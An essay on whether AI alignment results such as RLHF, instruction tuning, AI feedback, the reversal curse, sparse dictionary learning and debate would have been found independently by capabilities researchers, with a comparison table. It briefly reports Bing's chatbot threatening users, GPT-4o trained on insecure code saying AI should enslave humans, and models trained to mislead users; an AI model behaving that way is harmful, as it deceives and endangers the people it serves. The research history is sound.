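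The critic left Anthropic out of the count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also objected to counting the OpenAI team under John Schulman that built ChatGPT. The RLHF researcher thought Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had convinced him that it sped up commercial AI. He wanted to see RLHF teams in organisations that did not descend from the original group.

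The author lists show how hard that condition is to meet. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers before he co-founded Anthropic. Jan Leike was at DeepMind in 2017, co-led the InstructGPT work at OpenAI, and now works at Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, went to DeepMind and was a senior author on Sparrow. So the two other labs best known for RLHF assistants before ChatGPT had both hired from the group that started the RLHF work. There were no parallel discoveries of the RLHF assistant if the people who share this history count as one searcher, and two within eight months if each lab counts separately.

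Schulman is just as hard to classify. All three of OpenAI's language papers use a general-purpose training algorithm whose development he led, and he is an author of the InstructGPT paper. In 2024 he left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment, and about six months later he left Anthropic for a start-up.

The two men also disagreed about substitutes. "RLHF was definitely going to be done sooner or later", the researcher wrote, but he also considered imitation nearly as good. He thought ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success mainly to a free and simple chat window and to the public not knowing how good language models had become. Someone else in the argument noted that customers could already use an instruction-following model of the same generation, and it had caused far less excitement.

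The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. He suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that imitation was not an adequate substitute for RLHF. But outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained it. Others blamed the chatbot's use of live search results, or poor training data, since models elsewhere that had learned only from good examples did not show the same faults.

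In the cleanest comparison, by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only to imitate contractors' answers. The difference is real, but it measures how much raters liked the answers. Companies also worry about the rare answer that ends up in a newspaper, and average ratings are a poor measure of that risk.

The lack of other RLHF teams is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose independent labs would have started such projects at a constant total rate. At one per year, the chance that none started in two and a half years is 8%. At 0.3 per year, it is 47%. The critic's observation therefore makes a very high rate unlikely but fits a rate that would have produced RLHF within about three years on average.

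Discovering a method is also different from copying it. Ziegler and colleagues published their method and some code in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues released more than 64,000 comparisons in 2020. Any large company could have followed them, but few did, which suggests that capabilities researchers had the skill and could have had the knowledge, but saw little reason to try. Few organisations had a model as large as GPT-3 to try it on, either. After ChatGPT the incentive was obvious, and by July 2023 Meta had trained its Llama 2 chat models with RLHF, using more than a million human comparisons.

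This pattern fits the RLHF researcher's view that others would have done the work "when it mattered". It doesn't show when that would have been without ChatGPT, because ChatGPT made it matter. The two men can agree on nearly all the facts and still give different answers, because the critic is asking who would have done the work by 2022, and "sooner or later" doesn't specify a date.

Company records could settle more of this than further argument. The critic would be wrong about the population of potential discoverers if engineers with no ties to OpenAI's alignment team proposed plans for RLHF at Google or Meta in 2020 or 2021, and right if the proposals all came from people who had worked with that team or from alignment researchers elsewhere. A fair test of substitutes would train one base model both ways, with equal spending on data, and compare ordinary customers' complaints as well as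 their preferences.

### Instruction tuning without RLHF

A simpler way to make a model follow instructions is to train it on many existing language tasks, such as translation or answering questions, each with a written instruction attached. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published such work in April 2021. Google followed in September with a model called FLAN, and a large collaboration led by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, released T0 in October. All three groups mainly wanted models that could do new tasks without being shown examples, but getting a model to do what its instructions ask is also an alignment result.

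OpenAI's imitation-trained models were in beta by January 2021, so an alignment team probably had the earliest product of this kind. But several groups with ordinary motives reached much the same result within a year, using different data, and published first. That makes this a good case for counting capabilities researchers.

They reached a weaker version of it, though. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and had raters compare the resulting models with the one trained to imitate their contractors. The raters preferred the FLAN model 30% of the time and the T0 model 27%, partly because of the choice of tasks. About 46% of customers' requests were for new text, such as a story, and only 3.5% were for classification, whereas academic collections are full of classification.

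The comparison favoured OpenAI because its own contractors judged answers to its customers' prompts. Still, it suggests that the important advantage was knowing what customers ask for. Any company with a popular product would have learned that, whether or not it had an alignment team.

### AI feedback and the reversal curse

In December 2022, Anthropic described a way to replace some of the human comparisons in RLHF with comparisons by another AI model, which follows a written list of principles. Anthropic wanted to make its models harmless without having people label large numbers of harmful answers, and to find methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable. In September 2023, Google reported that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summaries. Its researchers stressed that human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

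Google adopted the idea nine months later and credited Anthropic, so this was not a second discovery. A second discovery was still plausible, given Google's motive. Anyone who pays for millions of human comparisons has a reason to ask whether a model could do the job, and by 2023 models were good enough to make it worth trying.

Two groups separately found the reversal curse, in which a model that learns from its training text that A is B often can't answer a question that starts from B. A group that included Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, published the result in September 2023. In their test on celebrities, GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time. Four days later, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Meta and Yuanzhi Li, who study how language models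 store knowledge, reported the same kind of failure in models they had trained on invented biographies.

The alignment group cared about what models can infer from their training data, partly because a model might work out facts about its own situation, while Allen-Zhu and Li wanted a theory of language models. The two papers appeared four days apart, too close together for either group to have copied the other. This is the clearest independent discovery among the cases here, and the failure is general enough that anyone testing a language model's knowledge might notice it. It is also one of the weaker examples of an alignment result, because being unable to name someone's son is not misbehavior of the kind alignment researchers usually worry about.

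### Reading a model's internals

Each unit inside a language model tends to respond to many unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. Sparse dictionary learning describes the network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list, in the hope that each pattern has one meaning. Neuroscientists developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how the brain processes images.

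In March 2021, researchers in Berkeley and at Facebook applied sparse dictionary learning to language models. They included Bruno Olshausen, who had helped to invent the technique, and Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of the idea that AI threatens humanity. Few people followed up. In September 2023, a small group of mostly independent alignment researchers showed that the method found patterns easier to interpret than individual units. Anthropic published a longer study about three weeks later, and the method then spread quickly.

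Capabilities researchers were 30 months ahead. The alignment researchers knew of the 2021 paper, but the independent group was mainly inspired by an earlier report from alignment researchers. The finding had existed for a while before anyone used it for the purpose that later made it famous. The Berkeley and Facebook group gets full credit if we count discoverers, but might get very little if we count only people who would have turned the method into a safety tool.

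The three-week gap between the independent group and Anthropic is less surprising given that both had read the same proposals and belonged to a small field whose members talk constantly. The gap is evidence that another alignment group could have replaced either one, but it is almost no evidence about whether capabilities researchers would have found the result.

### Debate and emergent misalignment

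Alignment researchers found other results first, and capabilities groups later found only something similar. In May 2018, three OpenAI researchers proposed training AI systems through debate, hoping that a human judge could follow an argument about a question too difficult to judge directly. In May 2023, researchers from MIT and Google tried to make language models more accurate by having several copies of a model compare and revise their answers, and found that this reduced mistakes. People call both methods debate, but the later one has no human judge and doesn't train the model.

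Capabilities researchers found debate five years after alignment researchers did, if debate is described loosely. They have not found it if the description requires that the arguments help a person supervise a more capable system. Their version is immediately useful in a product, whereas the original is useful only when models know more than their judges.

In February 2025, a group that again included Evans trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The group called this emergent misalignment and said they had found it by accident during other experiments.

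Thousands of people train models on narrow sets of code, so in principle many could have found the February result first. But that meant asking a coding model what it thought of humans, which an engineer checking whether the code works has no reason to do. The nearest parallel came from a University of Stuttgart group that studies AI safety and ethics, which had reported earlier that month that models trained to mislead users on one subject also produced more hateful and harmful text. In June, OpenAI published a study of the mechanism that built on the February result.

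### The cases together

The table gives dates of publication. The last column describes how closely the finders were connected.

| Result | First report | Others | Gap | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | US Army laboratory and Texas, September 2017 | 3 months | Separate lines of earlier work |
| Training text systems on a learned human reward | Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan, September 2019 | OpenAI, September 2019 | Under 1 month | Darmstadt knew OpenAI's 2017 work |
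| General assistant trained with RLHF | OpenAI, January 2022 | Anthropic, April 2022; DeepMind, September 2022 | 3 and 8 months | Shared staff |
| Instruction tuning without RLHF | OpenAI beta, by January 2021 | Allen Institute, Google and Hugging Face, April to October 2021 | At least 3 to 9 months | Largely separate |
| Feedback from AI | Anthropic, December 2022 | Google, September 2023 | 9 months | Google credited Anthropic |
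| Reversal curse | Evans's group, September 2023 | Allen-Zhu and Li, September 2023 | 4 days | Independent |
| Sparse dictionary learning on language models | Berkeley and Facebook, March 2021 | Independent group and Anthropic, September and October 2023 | 30 months | Later groups knew the first paper |
| Debate | OpenAI, May 2018 | MIT and Google, May 2023 | 60 months | Similar idea, different method |
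| Emergent misalignment | Evans's group, February 2025 | Stuttgart, February 2025 (a similar effect) | Under 1 month | Both study AI safety |

In four of the nine cases, alignment and capabilities groups reached the same or nearly the same result within a year of each other, without one simply copying the other. These cases are deep learning from human feedback, the learned reward for text, instruction tuning and the reversal curse. All four results were useful for products or visible to anyone testing models at the time.

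Someone else finding four in nine results within a year would imply a discovery rate of about 0.59 a year, some twenty times the 3% found in other sciences. That rate is almost certainly too high, because the cases here are famous and famous results attract more searchers. People are also more likely to notice a result that several groups published at once. Even a random sample of nine cases would be too small to estimate the rate precisely, since the 95% interval for the true share runs from 14% to 79%.

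Choosing other cases could raise or lower the share. Adding logical induction and the proposals for getting models to report what they know would lower it, since no capabilities group seems to have produced either. Adding the many methods for making chatbots refuse harmful requests would raise it. A trustworthy estimate would require listing alignment results and sampling from that list, which nobody has done.

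Motives are also hard to classify. Jaques and colleagues wrote about testing chatbots offline so that their behaviour is "safe and appropriate for humans", which sounds like alignment, though they mainly wanted better conversation. Christiano and colleagues wanted safer AI but wrote about making reinforcement learning useful for more tasks. Authors choose which reasons to state partly to suit the conference they are writing for. If a motive counts only when it would have kept the work going on its own, outsiders can rarely tell which one counts.

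The division blurs further when people move between groups. If someone learns a method on an alignment team and takes it to a product team, the product team looks like an independent discoverer. An alignment team inside an AI company also relies on engineers, computers and base models that capabilities researchers provided. The 2019 and 2020 OpenAI papers list Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models, alongside full-time alignment researchers.

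People stop searching for a result once it is published. After September 2019, anyone who wanted to train a language model on human preferences could read how to do it, so a researcher who would otherwise have discovered the method independently would have cited the published work instead. The Darmstadt group might have gone on to train a chatbot in 2022 or 2025, or moved to another subject, but by then OpenAI had done it.
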